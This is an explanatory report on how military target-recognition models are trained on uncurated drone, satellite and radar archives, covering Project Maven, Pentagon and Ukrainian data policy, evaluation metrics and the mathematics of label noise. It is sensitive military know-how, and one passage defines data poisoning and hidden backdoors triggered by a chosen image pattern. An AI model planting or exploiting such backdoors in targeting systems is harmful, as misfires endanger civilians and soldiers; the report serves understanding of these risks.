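# Training Military AI on Uncurated Operational Data Under Time Pressure

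## What is operational data, and how does a target-recognition model learn from it?

Operational data is what armed forces and intelligence agencies record in the course of their work, including drone video, satellite photographs, radar images and analysts' reports about them. It was collected for tasks such as following a convoy or watching a depot, not to train machine-learning models. Over the past decade, armed forces have begun using this data to build software for automatic target recognition (ATR), which means detecting an object in sensor data and naming its type.

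Curation is the work of selecting, checking, labelling, documenting and maintaining archived data so that it is fit to train or test a model. This takes months and costs money, and a force in a hurry can skip much of it. In a hypothetical but ordinary example, a command wants software that finds mobile missile launchers, the heavy lorries that carry and fire ballistic missiles. It has several years of stored drone and satellite imagery of the region to train it on.

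### Maven

The largest real programme of this kind is Project Maven, run by the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Deputy Secretary Robert Work founded it in April 2017 with a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Work told the team to organise a data-labelling effort and apply computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, delivering in 90-day sprints. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the first algorithms reached analysts that December, just over six months after the project began.

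Maven today usually means the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines sensor and intelligence data and helps staff to identify and prioritise targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users doubled between January and September, to over 100,000. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited the system with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Since January 2023, Maven's computer-vision work has been run separately by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, its Maven programme has generated millions of labels and sends its detections to several other military platforms.

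### The sensors

The launcher archive holds images from three kinds of sensor, and a launcher looks different in each.

Electro-optical sensors are cameras that record visible light. Their images are the easiest for people to read, but the cameras need daylight and a clear view. Infrared sensors record heat, so they work at night, but the same launcher looks different in their images when its engine is warm than when it has been parked since the day before. Heat is also easy to fake. In 1999, Serbian troops put pans of warm water in their decoys to fool NATO's infrared sensors, according to an article on bad training data in the trade publication Breaking Defense.

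Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from a moving aircraft or satellite. It sends out pulses and combines the echoes it receives along its path, which makes the image as sharp as one from a far larger antenna. It works day or night and through cloud. The image only loosely resembles a photograph. Metal edges and corners that reflect the pulse straight back appear as bright points, and a grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole scene. A small change in viewing angle can change which parts of a vehicle appear bright, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Labelling these images takes expertise, and even experts miss or misidentify vehicles, because some reflect weakly, some are partly hidden and some types look alike.

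Much of what researchers know about target recognition in radar images comes from MSTAR, a public US dataset from the mid-1990s. It contains 14,557 images of ten types of military vehicle, taken from aircraft at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. MSTAR is purpose-built, meaning its collectors knew which vehicle they were imaging and deliberately varied the viewing angle. Recent methods score so high on it that Zhou and colleagues consider it close to saturated. They also caution that results on it may be a poor guide to performance in real operations, because the dataset is small and its scenes are simple. ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese dataset released in 2026, has more than thirteen times as many images and covers 40 vehicle types.

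### From archive to fielded model

The first step is recording the data, which has already happened for an operational archive. A single drone produces many terabytes a day. Allen wrote that before Maven, a team of analysts working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of one drone's output, and nobody looked at most of what the sensors gathered. If the command had planned a collection, it would have flown over launchers it could identify, at several heights and in several seasons, and noted the sensor settings each time. Because it didn't, developers get whatever angles and weather the missions happened to produce.

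Next, the team selects which frames to use. Video at 30 frames a second gives 1,800 nearly identical pictures a minute, so a large set of frames may contain very few distinct launchers. A careful team removes many of the repeats and chooses frames from a range of regions, seasons and sensors. It also includes many objects that are easily mistaken for a launcher, such as fuel tankers, mobile cranes and lorries loaded with pipe. According to Allen, Maven wanted so many images because the model had to work across a huge range of altitudes, view angles, resolutions and densities of objects. A team short of time instead searches the archive for reports that contain the word "launcher" and takes the frames attached to them.

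Each training example then needs a label, which is the answer attached to it, in this case a box drawn around a vehicle and the word "launcher". Labelling is done by hand and is slow. Even the crash programme of 2017 had people label more than 150,000 images for its first training sets. In 2024 the agency invited bids for its biggest labelling contract to date, worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years. It said that Maven's algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling" (NGA, 2024). Breaking Defense reported that the startup Enabled Intelligence won the contract.

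Good labelling needs a written rule for awkward cases, such as decoys or launchers under netting, a second person to check the first person's labels, and a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and what was done to it. Converting what analysts have already written into labels is quicker and can be sensible, and NGA lists better conversion of analysts' structured observations among its objectives. But those analysts were answering other questions, and one who reported a launcher at a depot may have had no reason to mention two more behind the shed. Ordinary detector training treats anything without a bounding box as background, so the model would be trained to treat those two launchers as background too.

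Training is the most automatic step. The usual method is supervised learning, which *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022), a primer by a US Marine Corps officer, described as repeatedly comparing the model's decision with the correct answer. The model is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in an image from the training set, the collection of labelled examples used for training, and outputs a score *p* between 0 and 1 for "launcher". A formula called the loss turns the gap between score and label into a penalty. A common choice is −ln *p* when the label is "launcher" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is not. If the label is "launcher", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. The training program calculates how a slight change in each adjustable number would affect the loss, shifts them all a little in the direction that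 lowers it, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

Training reinforces any pattern of pixels that helps the model reproduce the labels, whether or not the pattern is part of a launcher. Where a label is wrong, training pushes the model away from the right answer. A low loss on the training set is also not enough. Whitty warned that too many similar examples can "overfit" a model, so that it misclassifies new images. Developers who have time check the examples whose loss stays high, since these are often mislabelled, and train several versions to compare. Under time pressure, they train once, usually starting from a model already trained on civilian photographs. This saves a great deal of labelling, though Zhou and colleagues note that features learned from optical pictures may fit radar images poorly.

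Developers test the model on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that they kept out of training. The test set is more useful the more it differs from the training data, so a strict team takes test images from other flights, places and months, and has experts confirm the labels. If a rushed team instead splits one pool of frames at random, images of the same launcher filmed a second apart end up in both the training and test sets. The score then partly reflects how well the model remembers its training images, rather than how well it recognises targets in new ones.

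### What the scores mean

A detector makes a false positive error when it flags a harmless object as a launcher, and a false negative error when it misses a real launcher. Testers summarise these errors in a few ratios. Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds, the false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that really are launchers. Papers often report a single figure, F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both precision and recall are high. If the detector draws boxes, testers also need a rule for what counts as a hit. One common rule is that the overlap between the drawn box and the labelled box must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

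Precision depends on how common the target is, which matters a good deal when targets are rare. Suppose the launcher detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it scans 100,000 image tiles. Half the tiles might show a launcher in a test set taken from mission reports, but perhaps only 100 would in a sweep of open country.

| Measure | Test set: 50,000 tiles with a launcher | Open country: 100 tiles with a launcher |
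|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 45,000 | 90 |
| Launchers missed | 5,000 | 10 |
| False positives | 500 | 999 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Both columns describe the same detector. Nearly every alert is right on the test set, but eleven out of twelve are wrong in open country. Plain accuracy, the share of all tiles judged correctly, would not show this difference. It is 99% in the open-country sweep, where a program that never raised an alert would score 99.9%.

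### Fielding and retraining

Once the command accepts the scores, engineers choose the threshold above which a score becomes an alert and connect the model to analysts' screens. SpaceNews reported that soldiers in units such as the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps already use Maven's tools this way to scan satellite photographs and drone feeds for vehicles and aircraft. A cautious fielding starts with a trial in which analysts see the alerts but nobody acts on them, and it includes a document listing the sensors and terrain the model is fit for. Both are easy to skip under time pressure. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, cites officials from two Pentagon technology offices who advised against rushing out a bare first version of AI for combat, as is common with commercial software. They warned that a model can behave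 unexpectedly once in use.

The work continues for as long as the model is in service, because enemies repaint vehicles and buy new ones, and sensors change. GAO called for continuous monitoring after deployment and gave the example of a maintenance model that learns from vehicles in the desert and does worse on vehicles elsewhere. Much of the new training data comes from users. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, let its analysts mark each output of a system with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Deborah Frincke, then its research director, told the conference covered by Breaking Defense that this feedback made the model stronger over time. The feedback is only as good as the analysts' knowledge. If an analyst approves a launcher alert that nobody has confirmed, a guess enters the next training set as a fact. Whitty compared a fielded model to a pilot who has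 to stay qualified, and wanted the performance of every retrained version compared with that of the last one. A team short of time could easily skip that comparison.

### How an archive differs from a purpose-built dataset

Some of these shortcuts can be made good later with money and labour. Other weaknesses lie in the archive itself, whoever works on it.

One is that it shows what commanders chose to watch. Drones circle suspected sites, so the launcher archive covers certain roads and depots much more than the rest of the country. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) pointed out in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that an accurate record can still be skewed. If forces watched some places or groups more than others, they also found and struck more targets there, and a dataset that records those strikes correctly will reproduce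 the imbalance. Collecting more data does not necessarily correct this, because war makes it hard to collect data evenly. *Known Unknowns*, an event held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was partly about that difficulty.

Few of the objects in the archive have a confirmed identity, either. The makers of MSTAR could walk up to a vehicle to check what it was. An analyst who sees a shape under a tarpaulin in imagery taken from several kilometres up usually cannot, and often nobody ever learns whether it was a launcher, a decoy or a crane. Engineers call a confirmed identity ground truth, and Whitty described military data labelled to that standard as scarce.

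The archive instead contains judgements, each made at a certain time for a certain purpose. An analyst with a minute to decide and a convoy on the road may reasonably write "probable launcher". When someone turns the report into a label, they tend to drop both the word "probable" and the date, so a site that held launchers in March still has that label after they have left. Reports also focus on whatever the command cared about that week, which can distort the picture of the enemy or of civilian movement. Blanchard and Bruun discuss this as reporting bias.

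Finally, the data is hard to combine because it comes from different sensors, in different formats and at different levels of secrecy. In 2022, officials in the Pentagon's research office told GAO that the data programmes report as available is "typically unusable for AI", mostly because it is raw and unlabelled. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, thought that labelling all the existing data would be too hard and preferred to have programmes store new data in a standard form. The Pentagon has since set up a War Data Platform, which its Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office describes as a source of standardised data access across the department. Secrecy remains an obstacle. James Mazol, a senior research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres.

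Data with this history can mislead the launcher detector in four ways. Label noise means that some labels are wrong, either at random, in particular conditions or because they are out of date. A spurious correlation is a link in the archive between launchers and something that isn't part of them, such as the concrete pads they often park on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data in the archive and the data the model receives in use, caused for instance by a new sensor, another season or a repainted vehicle. In data poisoning, an enemy deliberately corrupts the training data so that the model fails. Sometimes the enemy does this by planting a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the image.

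## Why train on the data already in hand rather than curate it first?

The main reason to train on an archive as it stands is to save time. A launcher detector that works tolerably this spring may be worth more than a better one next year, and analysts who use it will find some of its faults sooner than a team cleaning data in advance. The main reason to curate first is that other faults stay hidden in use, or are discovered only when a missile hits the wrong vehicle. In the United States, one department has published some strategies that lean towards using data as it stands and others that lean towards curating it first.

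### The Pentagon's policy of speed

The Department of War (2026) made the case for speed in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum of 9 January from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth called military AI a race, concluded that "speed wins", and told the department to treat the risks of moving too slowly as greater than those of "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the term or mention target recognition in that passage, but a programme manager deciding whether to spend four months on labels could fairly take it as guidance.

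In the strategy, Hegseth counted "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations" among the advantages that no other military can copy. He wrote that the "data advantage is meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it," and many of his orders aim to get that data out of the offices that hold it. Each military department had 30 days to give the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) its data catalogues, and intelligence data was to receive parallel treatment. CDAO may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can overrule it or take the matter higher.

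These orders all concern access to data, and the memorandum has no equivalent orders about quality. It sets no acceptable error rate for labels and no requirement to record who labelled an image. CDAO must report each month how fast the main projects deploy and update their systems, and future funding depends mainly on usage and mission impact. Assessing mission impact might eventually expose bad data, if someone traced a failure back to it.

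Teams face indirect pressure to skip curation, though Hegseth never told them to. Seven flagship projects had six months to give users a first demonstration, and one of them, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". CDAO ranks the projects that follow them by speed and impact. Teams working under these conditions have an obvious reason to leave the labels as they are.

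The strategy's best-known deadline, Hegseth's wish to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, applies to the general-purpose models that AI companies sell, not to a detector that the department trains on its own imagery. The new Barrier Removal Board could matter more for such a detector. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" included testing and certification as well as rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. The board could therefore waive an internal rule about documenting training data, but not one that Congress had written into law.

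In June, President Trump applied a similar policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. They had 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models and to submit standard methods for testing AI. Trump paid more attention to reliability than Hegseth had. Assurance is one of the policy's four pillars, and its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for a model trained on uncurated drone footage. Yet the public text has no specific requirements for label quality or provenance, and it mentions labelling systems only in a definition of the technology that agencies must protect.

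### What waiting costs

A hypothetical example shows why a commander might agree with Hegseth. Suppose 100 launchers pass under the command's drones each month. A model trained on the raw archive is ready now and finds 60% of them. A model trained on curated data would find 80%, but takes six months longer. After a year, the quick model has found 720 launchers and the curated one 480. The curated model catches up only after two years, when each has found 1,440. In general, it catches up after *c* × *d* ÷ (*c* − *q*), where *c* is the curated model's recall, *q* is the quick model's recall and *d* is the delay.

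The command can also field the quick model at once and replace it after six months with one trained on curated data. It would then find 1,800 launchers in two years, more than with either model alone. This is a good argument for speed, because the command can curate the data while it uses the quick model.

But the calculation counts only launchers found and ignores false positives, which at best waste analysts' time. It also assumes the command knows that the quick model's recall is 60% rather than 30%, which requires a test set with reliable labels. Finally, it assumes that money and people for curation will still be available once a working model is in use, when a commander may well prefer to use them for something else.

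The alternative to a mediocre detector is often no detector. Before Maven, nobody looked at most of what American drones filmed, so even a model that misses many launchers could find some that analysts would never have seen. There is some evidence from Ukraine of how much imperfect AI can help in combat. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study based on dozens of interviews, puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20% under manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. Crews who had needed eight or nine drones for a target often needed one or two. Those gains come from guidance that keeps working when jamming cuts the operator's link, so they don't show how well a detector trained on raw footage would do, but they suggest that a year's delay can mean forgoing large gains in combat.

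Early use also shows a team which data to curate. Hegseth wanted feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates faster than the enemy can adapt. If an analyst has to dismiss forty fuel tankers a day that the model wrongly flagged, this shows the developers a gap in the training data that they may not have thought of, and they can fill it without relabelling the whole archive. An archive also goes out of date while people clean it, because enemies change their equipment.

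However, this feedback mostly reveals false alarms. Analysts see the tankers that the model wrongly flags, but they don't see the launchers it misses unless someone searches the same footage by hand. If the archive's labels consistently omit launchers under netting, analysts may use the model for months without reporting the problem. How far early use can replace curation depends largely on whether anyone checks for missed targets.

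### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine has the largest known stock of recent combat video. By December 2024, a non-profit system called OCHI had collected 2 million hours of it from more than 15,000 drone crews (The Japan Times, 2024). Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports over 9,000 Ukrainian drones in the air.

In March 2026 the Ukrainian government opened some of its data to allies. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine promised foreign partners and Ukrainian companies a way to train models without direct access to sensitive databases. The platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.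 Most of the frames come from Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system. Applicants must have no ties to Russia and be under no Ukrainian or international sanctions.

Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, where the training takes place, and cannot copy the data. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own product's altitude, camera type or resolution, according to CSIS. Keeping the data on the platform limits leaks, but it probably also makes it harder for developers to check the labels themselves for errors, so they largely have to trust the ministry's curation.

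Ukraine's allies are interested in its data. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August that will give it access to Avengers Labs. Three days later, a defence source confirmed to the defence publisher Janes that Britain might use the data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

Developers can also get Ukrainian footage from a private company. Enabled Intelligence, the American startup that holds NGA's big labelling contract, announced a collection of more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war, which DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) described in June. It is open to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The company sells it as already labelled and validated, so that customers can skip those steps.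 Peter Kant, its chief executive, said the footage is valuable because it is real, with "every weather condition, every terrain type". His point about realism is fair when the alternatives are simulations and tidy research datasets such as MSTAR, but the footage can't include every terrain type, because one country doesn't contain the terrain of the Gulf or the western Pacific.

Kant did not disclose where the footage came from, and outsiders cannot check, though customers may know more. He also did not say how much of it is labeled. At 30 frames a second, half a million hours is 54 billion frames, too many for people to label one by one. The labels presumably cover a sample, or rely on software that carries a bounding box from one frame to the next.

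### Who labels the footage, and how good is it?

Ukraine curated its drone footage before training models on it, according to CSIS. In 2022 the defence ministry's Avengers team could find no existing product that recognised Russian equipment in drone footage, so it had to build training sets. The ministry lacked the staff to label them, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep the labelling consistent, the team wrote formal standards that covered image resolution, season and metadata (the recorded details of each image). The team called the result a universal military dataset, and can filter it into smaller sets for particular jobs.

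The Avengers team also built a separate validation set that shares no content with the training data. For a given Russian tank, the set includes examples in different colours, under camouflage, behind bushes and fitted with an anti-drone net. This is close to what the strict team with the launcher archive would do. The Avengers team then trained several small models, each for one kind of footage, because in its experience they were more accurate than a single large one.

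Label Your Data, one of the companies that helped with Ukrainian military data, says it has put more than 2,000 hours into a footage project. Five annotators worked on it for the first several months of the 2022 invasion, starting with video of occupied Bucha and Irpin, their home towns. The firm later kept one full-time annotator on the project, who now checks the work of volunteers.

Carefully tagged data is easier to reuse. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped to develop Ukraine's drone capabilities, told CEPA, another Washington think tank, that a company building an interceptor for Shahed drones can select thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and leave out the tanks and trenches. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, a human also validates what the software detects before other Delta users see it. If the ministry feeds those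 decisions back into training, it gets a steady supply of checked labels, though a quick look at a screen is less reliable than ground truth.

Ukraine's military had less time to spare than almost any other, yet it still wrote labelling rules and set aside validation data. Its experience is good evidence for gathering data in combat and updating models often, but much weaker evidence for skipping curation.

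The quality of the resulting data is unclear. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that a system trained on the Avengers dataset detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. This figure measures recall, and the ministry gives no precision or false positive rate. A detector can reach 70% recall while most of its alerts are wrong, as the launcher detector's sweep of open country showed. Calculating recall also requires a count of the targets the system missed, and the ministry does not explain how they were counted. It has not published an error rate for the labels either.

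The developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press were less enthusiastic than the officials. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders, and repeatedly heard that the quality of battlefield data is very inconsistent. The data is also often scattered across units and databases. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" said the difficulty was getting enough "properly labeled and cleaned" data, and that in his experience the quality of data and labels matters far more than that of the model. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on volume and said his system had trained on "millions" of videos, but he also credited "consistent high-quality training".

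### The case for curation

The Pentagon's own standard for good data is strict. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) presents the department's needs as a pyramid with quality data at the base, because analysis and AI both depend on it. An appendix lists questions that an office should ask about its data, including how often values match ground truth, whether there are duplicate records, and whether someone could have tampered with the data or poisoned it in transit. Under the strategy, data is trustworthy only if people can use it "without concern for flawed assumptions, resulting in potentially fatal outcomes".

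An honest team would have to answer "we don't know" to several of these questions about the launcher archive, which has unconfirmed vehicles and undocumented labels.

The 2023 strategy allows imperfect data if the error is tolerable for the user's purpose, and it directs offices to start with the data that matters most to their missions. Tying quality to purpose is sensible, because wrong labels are more acceptable in a detector that only sorts footage for analysts than in one that nominates targets. But the strategy sets no thresholds. Each part of the department writes its own measures, so an office in a hurry can write lenient ones.

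The Department of the Air Force's more detailed *Data Strategy* (2026), published in April, calls for every data asset to carry a record of its origin, each system it has passed through and each alteration made to it, along with an assessment of how good that history is. It also calls for more of the department's data to have documented quality metrics, but gives no target figure. The plan runs into 2031. It does not cover intelligence production data, which the Director of National Intelligence governs, so part of an archive like the launcher command's could fall outside it. A new data strategy for the whole Pentagon was still pending when the Air Force published its own.

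The Air Force admits that poor tagging and cataloguing have made most of its data impossible to find or use, and that it has no way to measure whether data is ready. It complains that people favour quick visual displays over the quality of the underlying data, which leads to poor decisions. It also admits that its documentation rules are so excessive and complex that practitioners struggle to keep up with them, a complaint Hegseth could also have made.

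There is also an economic argument for curation. Both strategies treat data as a product that many users share. If one team confirms that 3,000 images show a launcher and records how it knows, the next ten teams can use those images without repeating the work. But the first team does all the work, and a programme judged on speed has little reason to volunteer.

Some problems with the archive are contractual, and labelling cannot fix them. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its vendor contracts did not secure the right to do so. Jordan Kane is a former adviser to Congress and the Pentagon, and Hamza Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Data rights are the contract terms that determine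 who may copy and reuse what a system records. For example, a contract might let the military watch a drone's video in the maker's software but not use the video to train another company's model.

CDAO can order a military office to release data, but the order does not give the department rights that a company has kept. The time to obtain those rights is before signing the contract, when the department still has some leverage. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to count how many new contracts include data-rights clauses, as one measure of whether it is building the capacity to use AI. They also report that the department lacks a unified data architecture, a shared system for storing and connecting data that would give advanced models access to the operational data they require.

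Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators lose trust in a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then they bypass it. They are writing mainly about general-purpose generative models and a Pentagon that has cut its testing staff, but the point applies at least as well to a launcher detector. If eleven of its twelve alerts in the first week are wrong, analysts may still be ignoring it after the developers have fixed the labels.

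### What curation costs

Public figures on the cost are scarce. The largest is the $708 million ceiling on NGA's contract with Enabled Intelligence, which averages about $101 million a year. Actual spending could be much lower, and the contract covers many kinds of target.

The labour is easier to estimate. Assuming a person needs one minute to label a frame, labelling a dataset the size of Avengers Labs's would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 46 people. Having a second person check every label would double that. At the same rate, Label Your Data's 2,000 hours would cover 120,000 frames. A radar image or a vehicle under netting could take much longer than a minute.

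Secrecy delays curation because people who label classified imagery need security clearances. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that engineers wait most of a year for theirs. If a force starts recruiting annotators only when it needs a model, waiting for their clearances will use up most of the time it hoped to save.

A narrow job takes far less time. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, according to CSIS, and then updates every station remotely. The launcher command's task could be similarly small. If it picked 20,000 frames of launchers and their lookalikes, and two people spent a minute each on every frame, the work would take about 670 hours, or a month for four people. Relabelling several years of imagery would be a much larger job, and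 people who argue about whether there is "time to curate" often don't specify which of the two they mean.

### Are generative models learning from classified data?

The same choice now arises for generative models, which write text and answer questions. Errors in intelligence archives last longer if developers train a model on classified reports than if the model only reads them alongside a user's question. Reading a report leaves the model itself unchanged, so deleting a false report removes its influence on later answers. Training alters the model's adjustable numbers, and the only dependable way to remove a false report's influence is to train again without it.

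In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure facilities. The Decoder, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that until then the models could read such data but not be trained on it. The department would keep ownership of the data and planned to test the training on unclassified data first. The classified data includes surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which are full of the same kind of provisional judgements as the reports in the launcher archive.

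It is not publicly known whether this training has begun. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, but developers can tune a model for military users with unclassified manuals. As Mazol said, commercial data centres are not an option for classified training.

### Where the two sides agree

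The two camps overlap considerably. Hegseth's orders on data catalogues enforce a May 2021 Pentagon memorandum, *Creating Data Advantage*, which the 2023 strategy also builds on. The Department of Defense stressed data quality in 2023, but it also argued for deployment in "hours or days, not months or years" and expected data to improve through use. In *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, the Department of the Air Force presents its data strategy as directly aligned with Hegseth's AI strategy. In Ukraine, the ministry's Defense AI Center A1 lists both unified data standards and a shorter path to the battlefield among its functions.

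Kane and Chaudhry criticise the rush but accept much of the diagnosis behind it. They call the removal of barriers overdue and necessary, though insufficient. They report that a single security authorisation for software can take twelve to eighteen months, and they want provisional approvals to become the default for models that change quickly. Cutting that wait by a few months would save more time than the four-person labelling job needs. They also note that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating the flagship projects, which suggests that waiving rules is not enough to make a project fast.

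Kane and Chaudhry disagree with Hegseth about what a team must show before first use. Hegseth put testing and certification on his list of possible blockers and gave a board the power to waive the department's rules. Kane and Chaudhry would relax the security paperwork but keep a separate check on whether the model works, and they would keep any model out of a targeting cell until the team had shown its accuracy against human analysts. They have also questioned the June memorandum for requiring that new models go into use within a month, but the public text of White House policy contains no such deadline. The 30-day figure appears in Hegseth's January strategy.

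## How much harm do wrong labels do?

The damage from wrong labels depends much more on which images are mislabeled than on how many. If a tenth of the launcher archive's labels are wrong at random, developers can largely compensate by adding more images. If a similar number of errors are all on launchers under netting, the model may never flag a netted launcher, and adding more images from the same archive won't help.

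### How labels go wrong

Some labeling errors are random. For example, an annotator late in a shift may click the wrong button, which could happen on any image. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces the standard mathematical treatment of such errors to 1988. That treatment assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong.

Other errors fall mostly in one class. The reports in the launcher archive omit many real launchers but rarely include one that wasn't there. As a result, far more launchers than lorries are mislabelled. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a naval example, in which annotators may label small vessels as buoys but seldom make that mistake with large ones.

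Errors can also depend on the image. Camouflage, shadow and low resolution make a launcher harder to see, so labellers miss hidden launchers more often than those parked in the open. Weak radar echoes have the same effect. Ordinary human labelling probably produces many errors of this sort. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that a statistical test on Clothing1M, a popular dataset with real labelling mistakes, showed that the mistakes depended on the picture. Better labellers would reduce such errors. At a conference covered by Breaking Defense, Deborah Frincke of the National Security Agency stressed that AI developers need to work with veteran specialists, such as people who know how to detect camouflaged equipment.

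Finally, labels go out of date. If a depot held launchers for three months and someone labels a full year of pictures of it "launcher", three quarters of those labels are wrong. An out-of-date record is also at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Stale labels affect training much like errors that depend on the image, because they cluster on pictures of particular sites.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

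A short formula shows why random errors are so much less harmful than the others. Take all the objects that look a certain way in the imagery, and let *p* be the true probability that such an object is a target. Let *a* be the share of targets that labellers miss and *b* the share of non-targets that they wrongly mark as targets. An object can get a "target" label in two ways. Either it is a target and the labeller catches it, which has probability *p*(1 − *a*), or it is something else and the labeller marks it wrongly, which has probability (1 − *p*)*b*. Adding the two gives the probability of a "target" label:

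(1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*

This is the two-class case of a formula that *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) uses for any number of classes. A model that learns the labels perfectly will output this number instead of *p*.

If the errors are random and equal, with *a* and *b* both 0.10, the formula becomes 0.8*p* + 0.1, which is one half when *p* is one half. A model that flags every object scoring above one half then flags the same objects as a model trained on perfect labels. This holds for any equal error rate below one half. At an error rate of one half, *p* drops out of the formula and the labels contain no information.

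Random labelling errors increase the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy, because they shrink the measurable difference between a good model and a bad one. In the bound that Diochnos gives, that number grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − 2*η*)², where *η* is the error rate. An error rate of 10% multiplies the requirement by about 1.6, a rate of 30% by 6.25 and a rate of 40% by 25. A command with millions of labelled lorries can easily meet the larger requirement, but one with a few hundred distinct launchers may not be able to.

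Random label errors also narrow the range of the model's scores. If 10% of labels are wrong, even an object that is certainly a launcher gets a score of only 0.9. If engineers set the alert threshold at 0.95 to limit false alarms, a model that has learned the labels perfectly will never raise an alert. They can avoid this by using a small set of images with confirmed labels to choose the threshold.

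### When the labellers mostly miss targets

Now suppose labellers miss 30% of launchers and wrongly mark 2% of other objects, so *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.02. The formula gives 0.68*p* + 0.02, which exceeds one half only when *p* exceeds 0.48 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.71. An ambiguous object with a 65% chance of being a launcher scores 0.46, so the model treats it as background, whereas a model trained on perfect labels would have flagged it. A closer fit to the labels would make the model repeat the labellers' misses more consistently.

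If the 30% miss rate applies equally to all launchers, the developers can restore the original rule simply by lowering the alert threshold from 0.50 to 0.36, because an object with *p* of one half scores 0.36. To calculate that threshold, they need to know *a* and *b*, so experts must determine the correct labels for a sample of images.

No single threshold works when labellers miss launchers more often in some images than in others. Suppose a fifth of the launchers are under netting, and labellers miss 60% of those but none in the open. They miss only 12% overall, which a programme manager might accept. But a netted launcher is labelled "launcher" only 40% of the time, so the model gives it a score of 0.40 even when its shape is unmistakable, and never flags it at a threshold of one half. Adding images with the same errors only brings the score closer to 0.40.

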